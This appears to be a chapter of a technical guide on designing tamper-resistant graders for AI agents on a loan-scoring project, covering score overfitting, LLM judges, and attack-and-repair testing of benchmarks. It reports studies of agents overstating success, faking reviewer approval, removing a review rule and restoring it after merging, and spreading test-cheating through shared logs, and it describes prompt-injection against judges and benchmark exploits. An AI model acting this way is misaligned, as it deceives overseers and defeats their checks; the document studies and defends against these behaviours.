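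Later work found two weaknesses in the Ladder. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that it can overfit severely when the test set is small. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of data required grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Ten agents that share their findings are much like one participant with ten accounts, so the builder should make them share one Ladder.

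### Little overfitting among human entrants

Kaggle's contests are a large natural experiment, because entrants see only their public score until the contest ends. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. It found little to no overfitting from reusing the public set. Even among the top submissions, any effect was typically smaller than one point of accuracy.

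One speech-recognition contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test examples, yet its public scores didn't overstate the private ones. Most of the contests with large gaps had very small test sets, or public and private sets with different kinds of data. When the metric is accuracy, the results suggest using at least about 10,000 test examples, ten times as many as the lender has.

*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more worrying, but it highlights the contests with the largest gaps, so it doesn't contradict the average. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a better warning, from a contest on detecting the Higgs boson. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth on the private one. An agent in a loop works more like that team than like a typical entrant.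 Kaggle also limits how quickly entrants can resubmit, so an agent can submit far more often than they can.

### Agents that run hundreds of experiments

The most reassuring measurement for agents comes from *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). Claude agents developed models on eight datasets for up to several hundred rounds per task, receiving only a score from validation data they couldn't open. On all eight, that score stayed close to the score on data the agents never queried.

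Bertran and colleagues think this is because good strategies can be described briefly. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the first agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A description that short has little room for quirks of individual validation examples, yet the fresh agent matched the original model to within 5% at 38 of 41 checkpoints. But when agents could open the validation data and were told to maximise the score by any means, they overfitted at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

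Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *AIRA2*, with agents working on Kaggle tasks for 72 hours. Earlier studies had blamed overfitting when results got worse during long searches. The same decline appeared in *AIRA2* when agents scored their own work on changing splits of the data, but results kept improving with fixed splits, hidden labels and an outside grader. Choosing the final model on a fresh set instead of the reused one made only a marginal difference, so the earlier decline probably came from noisy, inconsistent scoring. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

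However, the final score can be almost accurate even when many decisions along the way were bad. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a loop of 200 rounds in which a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier per round. The harness scored every change on the same 2,000 examples and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Over 30 runs, the real gain averaged 7.04 points, and the final score overstated it by only 0.43 points on average. The earlier formula would give an overstatement of about 3 points for 1,600 independent, equally good versions with 80% accuracy.

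Yet 75 of the roughly 390 changes that the harness kept, or 19%, brought no improvement on a separate set of 50,000 examples. A larger evaluation set of 10,000 examples cut the overstatement to 0.15 points but still let through 71 such changes. Some of these may have been real improvements too small for 50,000 examples to detect. Changes like these have little effect on the final accuracy, but they fill the code with useless edits and mislead anyone who reads the log to learn what worked.

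Sun and colleagues' own method, REUSE, tells the agent only whether the harness kept a change, and requires stronger evidence as the run goes on. It divides a total error probability of α among all the comparisons that could arise. In round t, after p accepted changes and with K candidates per round, each comparison gets

δ = α / [t(t + 1)(p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where C(t − 1, p) counts the ways the earlier acceptances could have fallen among the rounds. With α = 5% and eight candidates, the first round allows an error probability of 0.16% per comparison. By round 100, after three acceptances, it is about 4 in 10^16. REUSE accepted only 3.2 changes per run on average, none of them false, and still gained 7.02 points. A plain paired test at the 5% level, without any correction for repetition, let through only four false changes in 30 runs, though its average gain was somewhat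 lower, at 6.45 points.

The Kaggle result therefore seems to apply to the final score if the agent gets only scores and the test set is large. It doesn't apply to individual edits. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples per task and Sun and colleagues at least 2,000, so the lender's 1,000 loans leave less margin than either study had. No agent in the three experiments was told to exploit the scores alone, and Blum and Hardt's simulated participant shows that such exploitation is possible.

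### Setting the budget

A query budget limits how many times anyone may consult the private score. The budget applies to the data, so starting a new run or changing the model doesn't reset it. It must also count queries by people, because an engineer who reads the private score and then rewrites the agent's prompt passes information back to the agent. Queries add up over the years. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

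The lender can choose the number of looks based on the smallest gain it cares about. If a gain of 2 points would justify replacing the current model, ten looks are too many, because picking the best of ten could produce a gain almost that large by luck. With three looks, picking the best of three finished models would add at most about 1.1 points by luck. At autoresearch's pace, scoring every experiment on the private set would use up three looks in about 15 minutes.

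Rounding the score helps less than it seems to. Rounding to whole percentage points cuts the possible accuracies on 1,000 loans from 1,001 to 101, but Blum and Hardt's proof that an ordinary leaderboard can fail still applies when the rounding step is as large as 1/√n, where n is the number of loans. For the lender, that step is 3.2 points, and rounding that coarsely would hide most of the agent's progress.

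A pass-or-fail reply reveals much less than an exact score: three such replies can form only eight different sequences, compared with about a billion for three exact scores. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. Their basic formula also limits the error for this kind of feedback. With 50 queries, at most seven improvements and 5,000 examples, the measured accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of the true accuracy at the first improvement and within 4.7 at the seventh, with 95% confidence overall. For 1,000 loans, the margins are 5.3 and 10.5 points. The largest gap they observed was 1.9 points.

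One agent memorised answers in the first study in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, where the failure reports included the expected answers. In a second study, the reports left out the answers, a held-out set was added, the agents were told about it, and the runs were isolated from each other. The memorisation disappeared. Because all four changes were made at once, it's unclear which one mattered, but withholding the answers takes no extra work.

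The lender could combine these measures as follows:

1. After each round, the grading service scores the new version on public.csv and uses the Ladder's paired rule to decide whether to release a new score.
2. At most three times in the project, the harness checks the current best version on test.csv and reports only whether it beats the lender's existing model by 2 points.
3. When the agent has finished, the final grader scores one chosen version on a second private set, made up of recent loans that nobody has used before.

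The lender should set the passing score for the last step in advance. If the model fails, the lender can use the loans in the final set for training or as the next public set, but the next candidate needs a new final set.

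## Using a second model as the checker

evaluate.py can count correct predictions, but some work offers nothing to count. Suppose the lender also wants a web page where loan officers enter an applicant's details and see the scorecard's decision with the main reasons for it. A script can confirm that a given applicant gets the right number of points. It can't tell whether an officer would understand the reasons or find the page easy to use. A person could judge every version, but an agent produces versions faster than anyone can look at them, so many builders use a language model as the grader.

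### Why a model tends to approve its own work

The easiest grader to set up is the agent itself, since it already knows the task and the code. When Anthropic tried this, the agents tended to praise their own work confidently, even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The problem is worst for design, where no test can show that the praise is wrong.

One cause is where the work appears in the conversation. A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each from the user or from itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models fix real bugs and rate their own patches, then compared the ratings with test results. When the user supplied the patch in a new conversation, the model rated a working patch higher than a faulty one about 99% of the time. That figure fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's own earlier turn, and to 89% when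 the model wrote and rated it in a single response. Most of the change came from higher ratings for faulty patches.

In another test, the patches followed malicious instructions planted in the code, and models were five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as their own work. Simply telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect, and more reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias, so rewording the question is unlikely to fix it.

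The other cause is that a model has the same gaps in its knowledge when it checks as when it builds. If the agent misread the lender's rules on joint applications, it will probably misread them again during the review.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic published *Harness design for long-running application development*, which divides the work among three agents that all run on Claude. The planner writes the specification, the generator writes the code, and the evaluator is the grader. The first version worked as follows:

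1. **Plan.** The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. It avoids detailed technical instructions, because a mistake there would carry over into everything built later.
2. **Agree on what "done" means.** Before each stage, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and they revise it until they agree. The agreement for one stage, a level editor for games, had 27 criteria.
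3. **Build.** The generator writes one feature, checks it and hands it over.
4. **Use the application.** The evaluator operates the running program through a browser, clicking as a user would, and also checks the contents of the database.
5. **Apply thresholds.** The evaluator scores product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below its minimum, the stage fails, so an attractive page can't make up for a broken feature.
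6. **Return failed work.** The generator receives a detailed account of the faults and tries again.

The criteria have to express matters of taste in terms a model can check. Anthropic found "Is this design beautiful?" hard to answer consistently, so it asked instead whether a design followed stated principles. The lender might require that an officer can find the three main reasons for a refusal without scrolling. The wording also influences the generator, which sees the criteria too. When Anthropic's criteria mentioned "museum quality", the designs started to look alike.

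Anthropic compared a single agent with the full harness by having each build a program for making 2D games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The harness produced a playable game with some rough edges. The faults the evaluator had caught included a fill tool that placed tiles only at the two ends of a drag.

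This comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed. It used one run of each setup, and the engineer who designed the harness judged the results. The planner also expanded the request to 16 features, so some of the extra $191 paid for a larger program.

In a later run with a newer model, Anthropic dropped the separate stages and ran the evaluator only after a complete build, this time of a music production program. The run cost $124.70. Three rounds of evaluation accounted for $10.39 of that, or about 8%. The two rounds of further building that followed the evaluator's feedback cost $42.77, about four times as much as the evaluation.

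The evaluator was too lenient at first. It would find a real fault, judge it minor and approve the work. The engineer read its logs for verdicts he disagreed with and revised its prompt over several rounds. Anthropic considers tuning a separate evaluator much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. Even after tuning, the evaluator missed bugs in features that took several steps to reach. Anthropic thinks a separate evaluator is worth its cost only when the task is beyond what the model can do reliably alone.

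Anthropic designed this arrangement to improve quality, not to resist tampering. The generator helps set the criteria, and the agents communicate through files that both can write. The lender's harness should copy the agreed criteria to a place the generator can't access before building starts. Ideally a person would also approve them, since two models can agree on criteria that are too easy to meet.

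### A fresh context

The harness should start the grader in a new conversation that includes the finished work and the agreed criteria, but not the conversation in which the agent built the work. Results from Khullar and colleagues strongly support this when the grader is giving ratings. The evidence is weaker when the grader is looking for specific faults.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, injected 150 errors into 30 pieces of code, technical documentation and presentation scripts, then compared ways for a model to review its own output. Song scored each method by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and a second review in the original session scored 21.7%. The difference between the first two could be chance. Asking the agent to look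 again in the same session therefore seems to be a poor use of a second review.

### A different model

A new conversation doesn't remove the gaps in a model's knowledge, which is the reason to try another model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, with models judging their own answers and those of others. They measure how much a judging model helps by its gain:

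gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 tasks right, and a judging model accepts 63 of the 70 right answers and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. Of the 75 accepted answers, 84% are right, which is 14 points above the agent's original 70%. If the judging model had accepted 24 of the wrong answers instead, only 72.4% of the accepted answers would be right, a gain of 2.4 points.

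Gains were largest when the judging model came from a different model family and smallest when a model judged itself. Models accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Judging helped most in mathematics and logic, where checking an answer can be easier than finding one. It helped less with factual questions, because checking those takes the same knowledge as answering them. The models were small or old by late 2026 standards, and the tasks had definite answers, so the gains may differ for larger or newer models, or for work without a definite answer, such as a web page.

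Models may also favour their own work just because it is theirs. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged medical answers ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing who had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that every model it tested that can judge images as well as text favoured its own work, and there were signs that related models favour each other's. A grader that looks at screenshots of the lender's page could have the same bias.

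*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to uncertainty. The study reproduced four earlier experiments, but replaced the judging model's own wrong answer with another model's. If the judging model still prefers the wrong answer, it can't be favouring itself. Whatever the cause, a model approves faulty work on tasks it can't do well itself, so a second model solves the problem only if it fails on different tasks.

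A second model often misses the same faults as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors among models that score work against written criteria, across two kinds of judging model and several vendors. Using the vendors' stronger models didn't remove these errors. If two graders each miss 40% of faults, together they miss 16% when their misses are unrelated, but still 40% when they miss the same faults.

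*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) extended the earlier experiment to reviewers from other developers. One review by the original model and one by a different model found 56.7% of the 150 planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

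The lender should therefore choose a grader from another developer that is at least as capable as the agent. It shouldn't treat their agreement as proof that the work is correct, since even the mixed pair missed about 65 errors.

### Its own tools and evidence

A grader that reads only the agent's summary can't check whether it matches what the agent did. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and compared their final reports with logs of their actions. In 67.9% of runs, the agent didn't read every file. Of those runs, 80.4% (about 55% of all runs) ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything.

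These agents were doing a reviewer's job, so a grader could fail in the same way. The harness should log which files and pages the grader opens, and reject the verdict if the grader skipped any required ones.

The harness could start a fresh copy of the lender's page in the grader's own sandbox and give the grader a browser and 20 invented applicants whose correct points are known. The grader would enter each applicant, take its own screenshots and attach one to every criterion it marks as met. This catches features that only look finished. When the evaluator tested Anthropic's music program, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. The tools also limit what a grader can judge. Claude can't hear, so its feedback on the music itself was less useful.

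### No shared write access

An independent review gives no protection if the agent can write the verdict. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) reports how often agents misled users or evaded review in 8,600 real coding sessions. Transluce, the AI research organisation behind the study, took the sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat and from its own staff's work.

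In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening or avoiding review without permission, and 1.8% contained a severe case of overstating success. The rates in Transluce's own sessions were 0.0% and 0.1%. A judging model classified the sessions, and a second model challenged every finding the first called severe.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes agents that claimed a review had passed before it finished, invented a person's approval, or wrote log entries reserved for independent agents. In one session, an agent that was only supposed to coordinate others saw one of them fail, did the work itself and marked it as a success. Another agent removed a rule that required an approving review, merged its change and then restored the rule.

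One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's instructions included detailed review rules. Without those cases, the rate would fall from 1.9% to about 1%. But many sessions had no review to evade, so the rate among sessions with a required review is probably higher than 1.9%.

To prevent a false approval from counting, the lender's harness should start the review itself rather than rely on the agent to request it. The grader records its verdict where the agent can't write, as with the scorecard's accuracy. The step that publishes the page reads only that record and treats a missing verdict as a refusal, so the agent writing "approved by the reviewer" in its summary has no effect.

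The record should include digests of the page the grader examined and of the criteria, so that an approval doesn't carry over to a later version of either.

### Text that tries to steer the grader

The grader still has to read what the agent produced, and a language model can respond to text in ways that evaluate.py can't. A comment in the code or a sentence on the page could contain instructions for the grader. Ordinary overstatement is probably more common and doesn't require intent to deceive. Dongmei Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied false or unsupported claims that agents later admitted to in real sessions, and found that overstated success was the most common type. A grader that accepts such claims may give the agent credit for results it didn't achieve.

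Structured input reduces how much persuasive text reaches the grader. The harness fills in fixed fields with the criteria, the changed files, the results of automatic checks and the grader's own screenshots. It leaves out the agent's summary and, where possible, comments in the code. It also labels everything from the agent as material to judge, not as instructions. This label helps, but the grader may not follow it because it is only an instruction.

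If the grader must assess the agent's claims, it should check each one against evidence. Transluce instructs its judging model to list an agent's claims and look for the tool output that supports them. If the agent claims that the tests passed but the log shows no test run, the claim is unsupported. Transluce also tells the model to give no weight to an agent's statement that a required review doesn't apply to its work.

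The grader's output should also have a fixed form. Transluce's judging model first writes its analysis, with quotations, and then answers preset yes-or-no questions. The lender's harness could require one answer per criterion and treat anything else as a failed review. The grader should have no permission to change the page or contact anyone, which limits the damage if submitted text steers it.

Objective checks should decide whatever they can. If a script finds that the page shows the wrong points for one of the 20 applicants, the work fails before the judging model sees it. The judging model sees only work that passed the script, and it can still reject that work. Steering the judging model can then affect only questions the script can't settle, such as whether the explanations are clear.

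### Cheating that spreads through a shared log

Agents working on the same project often share a log of earlier attempts so they can build on them. This log can also spread reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, where each working session counts as one agent.

The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, so each had a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy a particular test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task properly. In most team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. The harness labelled code in this record as accepted if it passed the visible tests, a deliberately weak check that also accepted cheating.

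| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| An accepted cheat from a teammate | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and almost always rejected | 34% |

These rows come from several experiments, so the difference between 94% and 34% doesn't measure the effect of a rejection. The 68% can be compared directly with the 96% of agents that cheated in the same experiment when the record had no note about an audit.

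Agents also cheated without an example to follow. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents that received this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it.

The AI reviewer ran on the same model as the workers, yet it approved only one of 172 cheats. This suggests that a separate copy of a model can be enough to catch a clear breach of a written rule. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. One likely reason is that the rejected code showed them how to pass the faulty test, which every honest solution failed.

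Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent warned the team in a chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record showed the cheat without a label, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. Cheating also carried over to new work within a conversation. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

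Honest work can usually pass in ordinary projects, so the 94% isn't a forecast for them. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Still, the results give good reasons to control what enters a shared log:

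- **Accept late.** The harness should mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, as Vaid recommends. Agents shouldn't see a provisional "accepted" based on the public score.
- **Keep rejected code out of the shared log.** The code can go into a separate log for the harness and human reviewers. Vaid hasn't tested whether removing it stops the spread, but agents can't copy code they never see.
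- **Remove reversed work.** If an audit overturns an acceptance, the harness should delete the code from the shared log, since most agents copied it even with a note attached.
- **Act on warnings first.** When an agent reports a faulty test, the harness should stop accepting work that depends on the test until someone has checked it.
- **Start new tasks with new agents.** Each agent should receive short notes instead of a long conversation that may contain an earlier cheat.

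Agents still need to know which legitimate ideas failed, or they will waste time repeating them. The lender's harness could write an entry such as "added length of employment, no gain on public.csv" and leave out the code. For an attempt that broke the rules, it would write only "rejected", because a description of the cheat could let another agent reproduce it.

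## Testing the grader and reviewing the runs

The lender's grader now has a handoff, a script, a pass rule and, for the web page, a judging model. Any of these can contain a mistake, and a mistake that passes bad work looks like success in the results file. The builder can find many such mistakes before the first real run by submitting work whose correct verdict is already known.

### Submissions with known verdicts

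The grader must fail an agent that does nothing, pass a known good solution, and fail known wrong solutions. Last, the builder tells an agent to pass without doing the task, and the grader must fail that agent too. The tests start with the easiest to run. The builder should stop at any unexpected result, since there is no use in trying to trick a grader that already passes an agent that does nothing.

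Suppose the lender requires an accuracy of 84.0%, which is 2 points above its existing model, and at least 90 of the 120 defaults caught. The builder could submit the following:

| Submission | Correct result | What any other result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No scorecard | Fail | The grader treats a missing file as a pass, or has picked up an old one |
| The 85.1% scorecard, which the builder has already scored in a spreadsheet | Pass, with 851 loans right and 96 defaults caught | evaluate.py miscounts, or the handoff damages the file |
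| The same scorecard with its inputs in a different order | Pass, with the same counts | The grader depends on a detail that shouldn't matter |
| The existing model's scorecard | Fail, with 820 loans right | The 84.0% rule has no effect |
| A scorecard that predicts "repaid" for every loan | Fail, despite 88.0% accuracy | The rule on defaults is missing |
| A scorecard with a word where a number belongs | Fail | A crash counts as a pass |
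| The attacking agent's best attempt | Fail | A way past the grader is still open |

Established benchmarks fail even the simplest of these tests. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested the graders of several benchmarks, including τ²-bench, in which agents handle customer requests. They used its 146 airline and banking tasks. In 24 airline tasks the reference solution leaves the database unchanged, presumably because the agent should refuse a request. On 23 of those tasks the grader checks only the database, so an agent that did nothing earned full marks.

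*Anchor* (2026) reports a cleaner result for 300 purchasing tasks in business software. On every task, the reference solution earned full marks and doing nothing earned zero.

When a known good solution fails, the fault may lie outside the grader. Zhang and colleagues ran the reference solutions for 66 Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks, and 33 did not pass. Of those, 22 failed their task's tests, ten runs produced no verdict, and one environment didn't build. Zhang and colleagues attributed the failures to their own set-up and dropped the tasks. A builder who skipped this check would have blamed the agent for failing half the benchmark. Harbor has a built-in agent that runs the reference solution, but tasks don't have to include one, and those that don't can't be checked this way.

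Checking that the grader accepts the reference solution isn't enough either. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that reference scripts don't always follow the paths an agent may take. This matters most when an agent wrote the grader, because such graders mostly err by rejecting correct work. The graders that Zhang and colleagues' own system wrote for Terminal-Bench accepted only 45% of the reference solutions.

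The most revealing wrong solutions are near misses, which leave out one step of the reference solution or change one value slightly. On 33 of the τ²-bench tasks, the grader rejected an empty run but accepted at least one near miss, and on average it rejected only 53% of the near misses. Of the 146 tasks, 89 passed every test.

The builder can also use near misses to check that every rule is tested, by deleting one rule at a time from a copy of the grader. Without the rule on defaults, for example, the scorecard that always predicts "repaid" should start to pass. If deleting a rule changes no verdict, none of the submissions tests that rule.

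A person has to settle any verdict that looks wrong, because the submission may be at fault rather than the grader. For example, a scorecard that lacks one input may still be good enough to pass. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 cut-down or altered versions of the reference result, but some of those changes were probably harmless. Zhang and colleagues also ran each SWE-bench Verified submission three times and dropped two of 140 tasks because their verdicts changed between identical runs.

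For the final test, the builder copies the whole set-up, replaces test.csv in the copy with invented loans and cuts off the network. The builder then gives an agent the grader's code and tells it to pass without building a useful model. The test uses a copy because the agent may damage what it attacks, and invented loans because real answers could end up in the agent's logs. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes using an attacking agent of this kind and discarding every task it beat. Terminal-Bench runs an ordinary agent, the reference solution and a cheating agent on each task proposed for version 3.0.

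If the attack appears to succeed, someone should read what the agent did, since it may have given up on cheating and done the job. If the attack fails, the builder has learned only that this model failed in this many attempts. An attack that works 30% of the time has about a 34% chance of failing three times in a row, but only about a 3% chance of failing ten times in a row.

The same procedure works for the judging model that grades the lender's web page. The builder can submit an empty page, a good page, and a page that is good except for one wrong reason for a refusal.

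### BenchJack and its eight classes of flaw

Known submissions mostly catch faults that the builder has thought of. To widen the search, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews published cases of reward hacking, sorts the causes into eight classes, and turns these into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark builders. The table applies the classes to the lender.

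| Class of flaw | How the lender could have it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | evaluate.py runs in the agent's sandbox | Grade in a separate sandbox |
| Answers within reach | test.csv is in the agent's folder | Store answers where only the grader can read them |
| Grader runs the agent's data as code | evaluate.py loads a saved model that contains code | Accept plain data in a fixed format |
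| Submitted text steers a judging model | The loan page contains instructions for the judge | Mark off submitted text, fix the form of the verdict and cross-check it with rules |
| Loose text matching | Any answer containing the word "repaid" counts as "repaid" | Require exact answers, and test with ones that shouldn't match |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | A crash counts as a pass | Submit empty work for every task, and count crashes as failures |
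| Trusting output the agent can influence | The harness reads the accuracy from a log that train.py wrote | Compute the accuracy again from the submitted file |
| Needless permissions | The agent has administrator rights | Grant only what the task needs |

Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to audit benchmarks. The agent reads the benchmark's code, maps every point where submitted work reaches the grader, and checks each one for the eight classes. It then builds an attack and runs it through the benchmark's official entry point. The attack may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal run, so a high score proves that the route exists.

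In May 2026 they reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. On nine of them, BenchJack's attacks got near-perfect scores without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, the attack worked on only one group of tasks. A high score on those benchmarks, taken alone, was therefore weak evidence of ability. The results don't show that published scores came from cheating, and agents rarely cheated successfully in the ordinary runs that CAISI searched.

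The number of flaws is a poor guide to the danger because most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Few of the 219 flaws came from shared environments, but one such flaw could expose a whole benchmark. Gaps in the scoring logic were common and usually needed a separate attack for each case. Wang and colleagues also note that some flaws, including many needless permissions, can be exploited only in combination with others.

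A second coding agent then repaired the benchmarks. Almost every original attack stopped working, but a new BenchJack audit found that only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable because their graders relied on environments that the agent being graded could change.

The four benchmarks that resisted attack better were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of the tasks on each were exploitable, and none were on WebArena or OSWorld. Wang and colleagues credit stronger isolation and more structured output. Isolation doesn't fully separate these four from the others, though, since they also list a shared environment among SWE-bench Pro's main flaws.

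Rerunning the old attack is a poor way to test a repair. If the lender's evaluate.py still runs in the agent's sandbox, the builder should move it out before patching anything else.

### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

BenchJack's repair loop has an attacker and a repairer, but nobody who tries to do the task honestly. A repairer could stop every attack by making the grader reject everything. In June 2026, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, added that missing role. Their loop starts with a task that an honest agent can pass, and each round has three steps:

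1. The hacker tries to pass without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts and can see how its earlier ones failed.
2. The fixer reads the successful attack and edits a copy of the grader to block it. If it judges the work legitimate, it changes nothing.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly against the edited grader. If it passes, the harness keeps the edit. If it fails, the harness undoes the edit and gives the fixer a record of what went wrong.

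The loop ends when three attacks in a row fail or after ten rounds. All three roles can run on a fairly weak model because the hacker can read the grader's code, which later attackers won't be able to do. Fixers working on different tasks also share their repairs, which saves work when many tasks use the same grading code.

To see how much needed repair, Zhong and colleagues had three frontier models attack 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks without seeing the graders. They found 323 exploitable tasks, or 16%. Their October follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, reports 409 of 1,860, or 22%, with the same number of successful attacks. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, the count rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. The papers probably differ in how they count tasks that appear in several collections. The agents were told to cheat, so the figures show how many tasks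 agents can exploit, not how often they do so in normal work.

The loop worked far better on KernelBench, which asks agents to write faster code for graphics processors, than on Terminal-Bench. On KernelBench, attacks based on publicly known exploits succeeded 62% of the time before the repairs and never afterwards. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the success rate of known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. The success rate of attacks that a stronger model devised itself fell from 39% to 17%.

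Part of the reason is that all KernelBench tasks share one grader, so every repair helped every task. Because the grader is shared, Zhong and colleagues could also measure the result on a single task. Terminal-Bench has a different grader for each task, and all its known exploits interfere with programs that the grader shares with the agent, so editing the tests does little to stop them.

The October follow-up moved grading to a separate sandbox before running the loop. Against Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, separation alone cut the success rate of known exploits from 95.4% to 18.3%, while the loop alone left it at 82.0%. Running the loop after separation cut it to 5.2%, though attackers that could read the grader still succeeded far more often than that.

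The KernelBench run also shows why the loop needs a solver. To save time, Zhong and colleagues replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution. Honest agents usually submit their code through a standard PyTorch function, as the task's instructions show, but the reference solution never calls it. The reference solution therefore still passed when the fixer blocked that function along with the attacks. By the end of the run, the grader rejected every attack, but it also rejected every honest submission from two strong models that had originally passed 98% and 90% of the time.

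The 0% for KernelBench was measured after a further repair. Zhong and colleagues showed the fixer that honest work was failing and had it relax two of the defences. Pass rates for honest work recovered to 98% and 92%, and the attacks still failed.

The lender could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the known good scorecard has six inputs, and a fixer blocks an attack by allowing only those six. The known good scorecard still passes, but an honest agent now fails if it adds the debt-to-income ratio, which the lender permits.

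Tests can reject honest solutions even when a real solver passes, because the solver shows only that one honest solution passes. On Terminal-Bench, which had a solver, a stronger model's honest pass rate fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task about repairing a statistical program, the new tests rejected agents that had made a reasonable change to the method.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* puts every repair to the grader through three checks. A model reviews the edit, the harness replays stored honest solutions, and a new solver attempts the task without hints. With these checks, Claude Opus 5's honest pass rate was 91.2%, close to the original 93.1%. Without them, it fell to 71.2%. One proposed repair passed all 11 stored solutions but left a necessary file out of the handoff, and only the new solver exposed the mistake.

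Editing the grader can't fix every task. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. From inside the container, secure deletion looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no test run there can detect whether the agent skipped the overwriting. The builder has to change the environment or drop the requirement.

### Reading what the agents did

Agents in real runs will try things that no attacker tried in testing, and a score alone doesn't show how the agent got it. The harness should therefore save a full transcript of every run, with each command, its output and every edit, in a place the agent can't write to.

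A review of the runs can start with unusually good scores. *Anchor* includes a scan for runs that earned full marks at a lower cost than the reference solution, which should have the lowest cost possible. The scan found none. The lender has no such limit to compare against, but an accuracy of 97% would deserve a close look when honest work has reached 85.1%.

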